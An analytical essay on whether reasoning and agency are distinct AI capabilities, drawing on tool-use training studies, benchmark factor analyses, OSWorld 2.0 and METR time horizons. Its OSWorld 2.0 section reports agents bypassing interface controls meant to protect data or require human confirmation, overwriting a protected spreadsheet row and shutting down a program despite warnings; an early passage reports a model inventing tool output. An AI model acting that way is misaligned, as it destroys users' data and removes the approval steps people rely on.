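In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), a model that could already reason learned to use tools by imitating worked examples. Its unaided accuracy on BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. Without an interpreter, it still wrote programs, made up their output and reasoned from the invented results, and 44% of its attempts ran out of space. Mixing text-only examples into the training brought accuracy back up to 49.0%. The experiment used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but it shows that a developer can improve tool use at the expense of reasoning.

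Reinforcement learning may also act on the two skills separately. *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) compares the parameter changes computed from reasoning tokens with those computed from tool-use tokens. Across 16 attempts, changes for the same type of token pointed in similar directions, while changes for different types were nearly at right angles. The paper concludes that an ordinary update is a compromise that improves neither skill as much as it could.

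If the two directions are exactly at right angles and equally strong, the compromise between them is their average, which lies 45 degrees from each. A step of a given length along it makes about 71% of the progress on each skill that a step devoted to that skill would make. But a small step along one direction leaves the other skill roughly unchanged, so "compete" seems too strong a word for this result. The joint update strengthens both skills because each trajectory contains both kinds of token, even if practice in one skill doesn't improve the other.

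Tool use seems to carry over between subjects. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) reports training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use code only on mathematics problems. The model then also did better in physics, biology, business and philosophy, while making more tool calls and giving shorter responses. Part of what it learned was when to use a tool, a general skill that is closer to agency than to mathematics.

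### From deep research to Kimi K2 Thinking

Deep research, a report-writing agent released in February 2025, was the first product in which OpenAI sold a model trained to reason and use tools together. It ran on a version of o3 that the company had trained by reinforcement learning on browsing and reasoning tasks. o3 itself became generally available on April 16. OpenAI (2025) says it used reinforcement learning to teach o3 and the smaller o4-mini how and when to use tools. When asked how California's summer energy use will compare with last year's, for example, o3 can look up utility data, write a forecasting program, draw a graph and explain the result. OpenAI also describes o3 using tools within its chain of thought, for example to crop an image or search the web before settling on an answer.

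With Python, o4-mini solved 99.5% of the 2025 AIME problems and o3 solved 98.4%. OpenAI warned against comparing these scores with those of models without tools, since a computer makes the exam much easier. OpenAI used about ten times as much computing power for o3's reinforcement learning as before, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement over o1 came from tools. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it planned to merge the reasoning of the o-series with the conversation and tool use of the GPT series, which would combine the abilities on the ladder's first three rungs in one model.

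Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, took the same approach with Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that anyone can download. Moonshot's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* describes it as a "thinking agent" that can make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help. Moonshot trained it end to end to alternate between reasoning and tool calls, according to the model card reproduced by the hosting company FriendliAI. When Moonshot released the model on November 6, 2025, it reported scores of 71.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 44.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, both with tools (TestingCatalog, 2025).

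The number of calls Kimi K2 Thinking can make shows how long it can keep working, not how often it succeeds. If a single error made the whole task fail, a model would need an error rate below 0.23% per call to finish 300 calls half the time. Kimi K2 Thinking more likely makes errors fairly often and uses the results of its calls to correct them. Such a model reasons to decide what to do next and acts to find out whether it worked, so a test of long tasks measures reasoning and acting together.

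### The general factor in benchmark scores

Another way to check whether reasoning and agency are separate capabilities is to compare how models rank on tests of each. If they are one capability, models should rank in much the same order on both. Rank correlation measures this, and is 1 when the two orders are the same and 0 when they are unrelated.

Epoch AI, a research organization that collects benchmark results, sorted 15 benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model that is good at mathematics therefore tends to be good at coding too. Agency wasn't one of the categories, so these figures are only indirect evidence about the second and third rungs.

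Researchers summarize such patterns with factor analysis or principal component analysis. Both explain the differences among models with a small number of hidden quantities. If one quantity accounts for most of the differences, it is a general factor, like the *g* that psychologists extract from human intelligence tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier work, including an estimate of 65.6% for this share and a study of 29 models that found separate but correlated factors, one of them for reasoning.

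Progress over time could produce much of this agreement. A model from 2025 beats one from 2020 at nearly everything, so scores would rise together even if the abilities were unrelated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tested this by removing the part of each score that a model's release date predicts. On five benchmarks and 19 models, the general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. Models that are unusually good for their date on one test therefore tend to be good for their date on the others, and progress over time can't fully explain the factor.

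Krakauer also found that the factor weakened when reasoning models arrived. It explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among those after o1-preview. But the last group has only four models, too few to confirm a change, and the leading models were close to the maximum on some of the tests, so chance differences in score could change their ranking. All four benchmarks consist of questions or short programming exercises, so at most the weaker factor suggests that reasoning was becoming less closely tied to broad knowledge, which would be a split between the first two rungs.

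### The second dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also includes tests of agents. It covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first principal component captures about half the variation in scores. Every benchmark has a positive weight in it, and the weights are fairly similar, such as 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, 0.28 for a mock AIME and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified.

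The second component measures what is left after removing the first. It gives positive weights to several tests of agents and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight in the second component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office tasks in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
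| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Visual understanding of simple physics | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

If two models have the same general capability, the one that scores higher on this component tends to be better at operating a computer and worse at research-level mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, led by the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". The five lowest were all from OpenAI, and GPT-5 was the lowest. GPT-5's low score means that it did worse as an agent than its general capability would predict, not that it is a poor agent.

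A model's position on the component seems to depend more on which company made it than on whether it reasons at length, and Epoch AI points to Anthropic's focus on coding agents. GPT-4o, a chat model, is at the same end as o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason with tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lacked extended reasoning, is at the other end, next to Claude models that had it. The component therefore doesn't separate chat models from reasoning models, as a boundary between the second and third rungs might.

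This second component was only borderline significant when Epoch AI compared it with random data. Many models lacked scores on many of the tests, and Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from the nearest available ones, which may have exaggerated or hidden some differences. On its own, the analysis is weak evidence for a separate agentic ability.

A more recent model has the profile that such an ability would produce. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report on a family of open models, describes its 375-billion-parameter model as close to the leading closed models on agentic tasks. The model beat two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in a banking test, but both were well ahead of it in expert scientific reasoning, its main weakness. Another open model, GLM-5.2, came first on a test of command-line work, with K2-Horizon second, and was far ahead on CritPt, a set of research problems in physics.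 Models with similar agentic abilities can therefore differ widely in scientific reasoning.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but companies pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce much the same correlations. McGrew, drawing on his experience at OpenAI, said that work on mathematics also makes a model better at legal reasoning, which supports the deep view. Epoch AI took the second component as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's work on agents had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

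### Reasoning without a chain of thought

The reasoning discussed so far is written out before the model acts, but by 2026 models could also do a good deal of reasoning without writing it down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test from September 2026 in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to begin its reply with the final answer. The test estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model gets right half the time. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5.

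The estimate is rough because the model got nearly everything right on ten of the 37 benchmarks. A curve fitted to the 31 short-answer benchmarks put its time horizon at two and a half hours, which the evaluators thought too high. They added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks 2 to 96 hours long and assumed that the model would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Other reasonable assumptions gave horizons between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was only about a minute and a half.

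The individual scores don't depend on those assumptions. GPT-6 Astra solved 77% of a set of competition mathematics problems without written reasoning, up from 39% for GPT-5.5, and 55% of the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, up from 1%. On GPQA Diamond it scored 89%, well above o1's result with a chain of thought. Some of these questions have been public for years and may be in the training data, but that is unlikely to explain gains across so many tests.

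Another result suggests that the model was calculating and not just remembering. When the evaluators added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each competition problem, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contained no information about the problem, but they gave the model more text to process before it answered.

These tasks involve no tools, so they measure reasoning and not agency. They matter for the ladder because they show that a model can still reason when its written reasoning is turned off. So when an agent does equally well with and without a chain of thought, as Claude Opus 4.1 did on the software tasks of 2025, the task may still have required reasoning that the agent didn't write out.

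### How a small difference can reverse the order

The training experiments and the benchmark statistics are compatible. Developers can train reasoning and tool use in one process, and models differ mostly in general capability. But one skill can still lag behind the other, as tool use did in R1 and reasoning did in K2-Horizon.

A simple example shows how this can change the order of arrival. Suppose that general capability, *g*, rises steadily, and that a company can favor agency over reasoning in its models, so that their reasoning score is *g* − *t* and their agentic score is *g* + *t*. Suppose also that level 2 requires a reasoning score of 10 and level 3 requires an agentic score of 12. If *t* is 0, the company reaches the levels in the ladder's order, level 2 when *g* is 10 and level 3 when *g* is 12. If *t* is 1.5, it reaches level 3 first, when *g* is 10.5, and level 2 when *g* is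 11.5.

In general, the order reverses when the tilt is more than half the distance between the two thresholds. If the thresholds are close together, a second dimension can therefore determine which level comes first, even when it is small compared with the general factor. This is roughly what happened in late 2024, when Anthropic's best model led on software tasks and OpenAI's led in mathematics. If level 3 instead means several days of dependable work, its threshold is much higher, and a company would need a far stronger tilt to reach it before having a good reasoner.

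## Coding agents and computer-use agents

OpenAI's ladder has one level for agents, but since 2024 developers have measured two kinds of agent separately. A coding agent reads files, edits them and runs commands, so nearly everything it handles is text. A computer-use agent operates a graphical interface with a mouse and keyboard, as a person does. A model can be much better at coding than at computer use, as the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in October 2024.

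### Scores from 2024 to 2026

| Date | Software repair | Screen-based work |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | 22.4% on SWE-bench Verified (GPT-4) | Below 10% on OSWorld |
| October 2024 | 49.0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 14.9%, or 22% with more steps (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Late 2025 | 71.3% (Kimi K2 Thinking) | 72.6% (GPT-5 combined with Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Mid-2026 | 95.0% (Claude Fable 5) | 86.0% (Claude Fable 5) |
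| Late 2026, harder tests | 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 44.3% on OSWorld 2.0 (Claude Opus 5) |

The late-2025 row flatters screen-based work, because it compares one freely downloadable model with a combination of two leading closed ones.

XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released the computer-use benchmark OSWorld in April 2024. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes the corrected version that the lab released in July 2025. A typical task is to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation. The median task takes a person about two minutes, and the college students who tried the original tasks completed 72.36% of them. In 2025, Epoch AI put the best AI score at a little over 40%.

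Agents passed the students around the end of that year. Aigazine reported the 72.6% score in December 2025, which put the agent ahead of the students by about one task. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored 72.7% on its own, according to LLM Stats' *OSWorld*, and Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* lists GPT-5.4 at 75%. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% using only the screen, and the best system of any kind had reached 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*.

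The date when agents overtook people is approximate, because the students worked on the 2024 tasks and the later agents worked on tasks that XLANG Lab had repaired. Epoch AI found that the July 2025 update changed most of the instructions and that XLANG Lab had since changed another 10%. People would probably do better on the repaired tasks too, so agents may have overtaken them somewhat later than the scores suggest. Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, so the benchmark measures little above 90%.

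SWE-bench Verified has no human success rate for agents to exceed. Programmers resolved every issue in it, but the benchmark includes only estimates of how long an engineer would need to fix each one.

### Why SWE-bench Verified stopped being useful

According to gentic.news, a site that tracks AI agents, Claude Fable 5 scored 95% on SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. A score of 95% leaves only 25 of the benchmark's 500 issues unresolved, too few to separate the best models.

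The high scores are also hard to trust. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. If a test accepts only the wording or structure of the original human fix, a model that remembers the fix has an advantage over one that solves the problem independently.

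SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, reduces the first fault by using issues that models are less likely to have seen. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. FrontierCode also redefines success as a patch that the project's maintainers would accept (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). Graders run hidden tests and apply a checklist that a maintainer wrote. The checklist covers correct behavior, damage to existing features, clean style and the project's conventions (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*).

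The coding company Cognition launched version 2.0 of its software test FrontierCode in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it the next month, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In early December, the top scores on other recent software tests were 71.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, 39.3% on Senior SWE-bench and 16.6% on SWE-bench CLI, according to Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page. So even for software alone, the date when agents "arrived" depends heavily on the test.

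### OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab replaced its OSWorld benchmark in June 2026. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as the original tasks. In one workflow, the agent has to file an expense claim, which involves reading the company's rules, finding receipts in an email account, matching them to bank charges, looking up an employee number in an earlier report and responding to an email that arrives partway through.

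Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, but it completed only 20.6% of the new tasks. On average, it passed 54.8% of the checkpoints in each task. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the tasks. Claude's attempts cost about $72 each, or roughly $350 per completed task. Two annotators worked through every task to confirm that it could be done, but the benchmark doesn't include a human success rate.

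Scores have risen a lot since June, but the reported figures don't give a reliable ranking of models. By early December, Snorkel AI, a data company that helped with the benchmark, listed Claude Opus 5 at 44.3% full completion and 77.7% of checkpoints. It also listed another run of the same model, at the same effort setting, at 31.4%. Steel.dev, which collects scores from several sources, warns that XLANG Lab's June and August releases differ in both tasks and grading. OpenAI reported 72.6% of checkpoints for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes per task, but on a subset that runs offline.

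### METR's comparison across domains

METR first measured time horizons, the length of task that the best models could complete half the time, on software and research tasks. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) applied the same measure to nine existing benchmarks. Software, mathematics contests and science questions all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, so a software horizon of 100 minutes would correspond to 1 to 2.5 minutes for computer use.

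Horizons were growing at similar rates in both areas. A 40- to 100-fold gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, which would take 21 to 27 months at four months per doubling. This is why METR described computer use as about two years behind.

The estimate for OSWorld is rough. METR had only overall scores for the benchmark, so it had to assume that success falls with task length as steeply as it does, on average, in METR's software tasks.

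On short tasks, the gap between coding and computer use has mostly closed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 34 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than on OSWorld, while Claude Fable 5 scored only 9 points higher. But the gap would narrow even if computer use stayed two years behind, because both time horizons eventually become much longer than the tasks in the two tests.

The longer workflows in OSWorld 2.0, which typically take 1.6 hours, allow a better check. Applying METR's average slope to them gives Claude Opus 4.8 a horizon of about 20 minutes in June 2026. That is within the 13 to 34 minutes expected if a horizon of 1 to 2.5 minutes in March 2025 had doubled every four months. In May, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its software tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If the best software horizon was around 16 hours, it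 was still about 48 times the horizon for screen work.

By the same method, the two scores for Claude Opus 5 give horizons of about 40 and 75 minutes, so computer use may have started to catch up in the second half of 2026. These calculations treat every workflow as equally long and assume a slope that fits poorly. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20% to 24% of workflows shorter than 45 minutes, fewer than the slope predicts. *OSWorld 2.0* classes only 11% of tasks that should take a person less than half an hour as easy for agents, and 44% as hard. It concludes that trends in software horizons apply only partly to general computer use.

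### What makes screen work harder

Language models receive code as text, the kind of data they learned from most, but they receive a screen as an image and have to turn "the close button" into a pair of coordinates. The OSWorld paper examined 550 failures of early agents and found that more than 75% included inaccurate clicks, often after the agent had written out a correct plan. Images can't explain the whole lag, though, because another benchmark, WebArena, lets agents read the underlying text of a web page, and METR found time horizons there about as short as on OSWorld.

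*OSWorld 2.0* attributes most failures of computer-use agents to forgetting constraints, missing new information, guessing when they should have asked the user or not checking their work, so clicking was no longer the main problem by 2026. Coding agents can make these mistakes too, but they avoid many of the consequences because the issue, code and tests are all in the repository and usually don't change while the agent thinks. In a purchasing workflow from OSWorld 2.0, by contrast, a chat message changes the rules while the agent is reading another request. In a hotel booking, a pop-up keeps moving, so its close button is no longer where the screenshot showed it when the agent clicks.

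Feedback is also weaker than in a software project, where failing tests reveal many mistakes. An expense system may accept a claim with the wrong account code and give the agent no sign of the error. The agents in OSWorld 2.0 spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from errors and repairing them.

Mistakes in code are usually easy to undo, because version control can restore earlier files and a person can reject the patch. A submitted expense claim is harder to take back. In one OSWorld 2.0 run, an agent repeatedly shut down an office program and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

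The same differences affect training. A software project with tests supplies verifiable rewards, so a developer can train on a very large number of attempts without paying anyone to grade them. Office work leaves much less usable material because people rarely publish complete workflows that contain private data or a company's own tools. XLANG Lab had a small group of trained annotators write about 90% of its tasks and set up 31 imitation websites. Developers can build training environments this way, but it is slow and expensive. They also have commercial reasons to work on code first.

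### Errors of perception

Even the strongest models still commonly make visual mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

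Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text. Progress on level 2 of the ladder therefore does not automatically fix one of the main weaknesses of agents at level 3. The 73% is a share of errors, so it depends partly on how many visual questions the exam contains, and the pictures are not screenshots of office software. But an agent that misread even 3% of screens would make about three such mistakes in a workflow of 100 screens.

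*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found a similar pattern with a different set of images. Of 8,573 failures by 24 models, 53% were errors in visual perception and only 5% in abstract reasoning. Most of the rest were errors in inferring things the image implies but doesn't show.

Models do well at some kinds of perception, however. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was better than people at judging distances and positions. On questions about the relative positions of objects, it scored 94.2% and people scored 87.2%, though the comparison is only rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides vision into 21 abilities. GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of them but was behind Qwen-3.8-Max in color perception. Vision may therefore improve overall but keep specific weaknesses that repeatedly cause problems for an agent.

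### Code in place of clicks

These two series don't give a single arrival date for the agent rung. If completing half of a set of short tasks is enough, coding agents reached level 3 in late 2024 and computer-use agents during 2025. That comparison favors computer-use agents, because their tasks were much shorter. If level 3 requires several days of work for a user, as the OpenAI spokesperson defined it, computer-use agents were still far from it in June 2026. None of the models in *OSWorld 2.0*'s analysis by task length completed any workflow longer than 163 minutes.

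A defender of the single rung could reply that clicking is only one way to use a computer. Coding agents now do much general office work by writing programs, so a lag in screen control may not matter. Good evidence supports this reply. Epoch AI judged that about 15% of the original OSWorld tasks need only a command line, and that scripts can replace much of the clicking in another 30%. For example, an agent can fill blank cells in a spreadsheet by editing the file with a few lines of Python. Newer tests often allow this approach. Agents' Last Exam, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 47.5%, lets agents use any suitable tools for professional work, and only 34% of its public tasks list graphical software as the main tool.

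OSWorld 2.0 shows where the approach fails. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to programs, while Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between these and the screen. GPT-5.5 was less likely to score zero on a task, but Claude Opus 4.7 finished more tasks. In the purchasing workflow, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval. With one run per task, this comparison can't show that the choice of method caused the difference in scores.

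The two models bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their runs, and some of the controls they avoided exist to protect data or to make a person confirm a decision. An employer might accept a script that renames files but not one that skips the approval screen for a payment.

The reply therefore holds for work that an agent can reach and check through files and commands, but not for work whose rules appear only on the screen, where the later arrival of computer-use agents still matters. Work done through files and commands could reasonably count as one kind of agency, whether the result is a program or a spreadsheet.

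## METR's time horizons and the agent level

OpenAI's single agent level covers both an agent that fixes a small bug and one that completes a week-long project, because both pursue a goal with tools. The company's spokesperson set the threshold at several days of actions but gave no success rate. METR's time horizons supply one for software tasks. They treat agency as a quantity that grows, so the date when agents arrived depends on the task length and success rate required.

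### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to complete each task as fast as they can. It defines the task's length as the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. An AI agent then attempts the same task, usually six times, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure.

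METR next fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. If *P* is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, the curve is

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. It falls by *β* each time the task length doubles, and *α* sets the overall level for the model. At the 50% time horizon the odds are even, so the left side is 0 and log₂ *t* equals *α*/*β*. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, so the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 2^(1.386/*β*).

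When OpenAI released GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) collected the model's time horizons, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The first is about 5.5 times the second, which implies a *β* of about 0.56, so each doubling of task length cuts GPT-5's odds of success by about 43%. It would succeed 36% of the time on a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, and about 13% of the time on one ten times as long.

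A time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can do, using human working time as the unit. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent can run unattended for two hours. According to METR, agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task, because many people could work on them in parallel. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

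### From seconds to a work week

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | A few seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes | |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | About 1 to 4.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
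| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | |
| GPT-6 Astra | By September 2026 | About a work week | |

These estimates come from successive versions of METR's task suite, so small differences between neighboring rows mean little. For example, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a revision of the paper that introduced the method, raised METR's estimate for o3 to about 110 minutes.

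The intervals widened as the models improved because METR was running out of difficult tasks. Its first suite had 170 tasks, but only 14 took a person eight hours or more. The version METR (2026) released in January had 228, including 31 of that length, but still none over 30 hours. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, the results show that its horizon is long but not how long. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12, which is about a year of progress at the rate METR found in 2026. In May METR therefore gave only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview.

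METR replaced the chart on November 20, 2026, with an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

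That is much faster than the seven-month doubling time METR first estimated for the years since 2019. A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, and a 3.6-month one multiplies it by ten. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had already noticed the change in August 2025, when *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

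Even people close to the data expected slower growth. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. By early March, after the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR reported a horizon of a work week, the top of Cotra's range, with six weeks of the year left.

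### The half-life model

METR chose the logistic curve for convenience, and it doesn't explain why agents fail more often on longer tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed an explanation in 2025. Suppose that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal error in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate then decays as a radioactive substance does, and the 50% horizon *h* is its half-life:

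*P*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

This is the formula *pⁿ* with minutes in place of steps. It describes each model with one number, the half-life, while the logistic curve uses two. The half-life determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the half-life, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it.

Ord found that this simple model fit METR's early results fairly well. Evidence from mathematics is similar. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fits exponential and logistic curves to AI results on Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. The two curves rank the AI models in nearly the same order and give horizons of similar size.

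The two curves differ more at high success rates and on very long tasks:

| Prediction for GPT-5 | Half-life model | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 99% time horizon | 2 minutes | About 30 seconds |
| Success on a task 10 times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 13% |

Both columns start from the same 50% horizon. METR's 25-minute figure comes from the logistic curve, so it doesn't refute Ord's model. METR publishes no 99% horizons because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

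Repeated attempts give stronger evidence against a single constant risk. Among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every task of that length carried the same risk, each attempt would have close to a 50% chance of success, and all six attempts would have the same result on fewer than one task in ten, instead of the observed two in three. So GPT-5's success depends heavily on the kind of task as well as its length, and an employer could rely on it for some two-hour jobs despite its average success rate of about 50%.

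### Uncertain times and an uneven scale

Several critics have criticized the human task times that METR uses to calculate its horizons. METR has no valid timings for 29% of its tasks and uses an expert's figure instead. It also averages only the successful attempts, although a task that most people fail is presumably harder than its successful times suggest. A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting the failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all the models alike shifts the trend line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR may have given the harder tasks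 to more skilled people, which would change the slope.

Another objection, which the blogger shash42 made in *How to game the METR plot* in December 2025, is that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves just one more task is almost certain to continue the exponential trend. This is somewhat convincing where the suite has few tasks, as it did above eight hours, but less so as a general explanation of the trend. METR doesn't use release dates when it estimates a horizon, so the fitting doesn't force the points onto a line over time. METR also found that an exponential trend described the models released up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

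The most careful statistical criticism is *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), which reanalyzes METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time its length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship between length and difficulty from the data. They found that it is close to METR's assumption over most of the range, but that difficulty barely increases between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30.

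Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The correction matters most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. Nguyen and Fithian's versions also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better, on all 12 of their measures.

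They don't dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each model's ability without converting it into minutes, the rescaled results almost exactly matched METR's horizons. So METR's chart may be a good record of how capable the models were, even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

The warning about longer tasks applies more directly to the agent level. Difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate for tasks longer than 30 hours. If it flattens out again, an agent that can do two days of work will soon be able to do a week's. If it steepens, the same step could take years.

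### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have answers that a program can check. METR acknowledges that most jobs aren't like that, and warns that an eight-hour horizon corresponds to eight hours of work by a new employee or freelancer, not by someone who knows the project. Agents did worse on its messier tasks, and their results fell substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. The models in the November update were also weaker on tasks that require judgment.

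Evidence from real workplaces points the same way. Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

The largest discrepancy is in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). OpenAI and Google have published data on how long a task their models can do in the companies' internal research. Naam compared these figures with 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

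Part of this gap may come from the extrapolation, since Naam did not compare METR's own measurements of the same models, and the companies may define task length or success differently from METR. But a factor of 33, which is five doublings or 18 months at the November rate, is too large to dismiss. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted, which would mean that the lag in real work is growing rather than staying at 18 months.

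### MirrorCode

Time horizons can also underestimate what agents can do. MirrorCode, a benchmark Epoch AI built with METR, tests whether an agent can recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. The agent can run the original program, and it passes if its version produces the same output on a set of tests.

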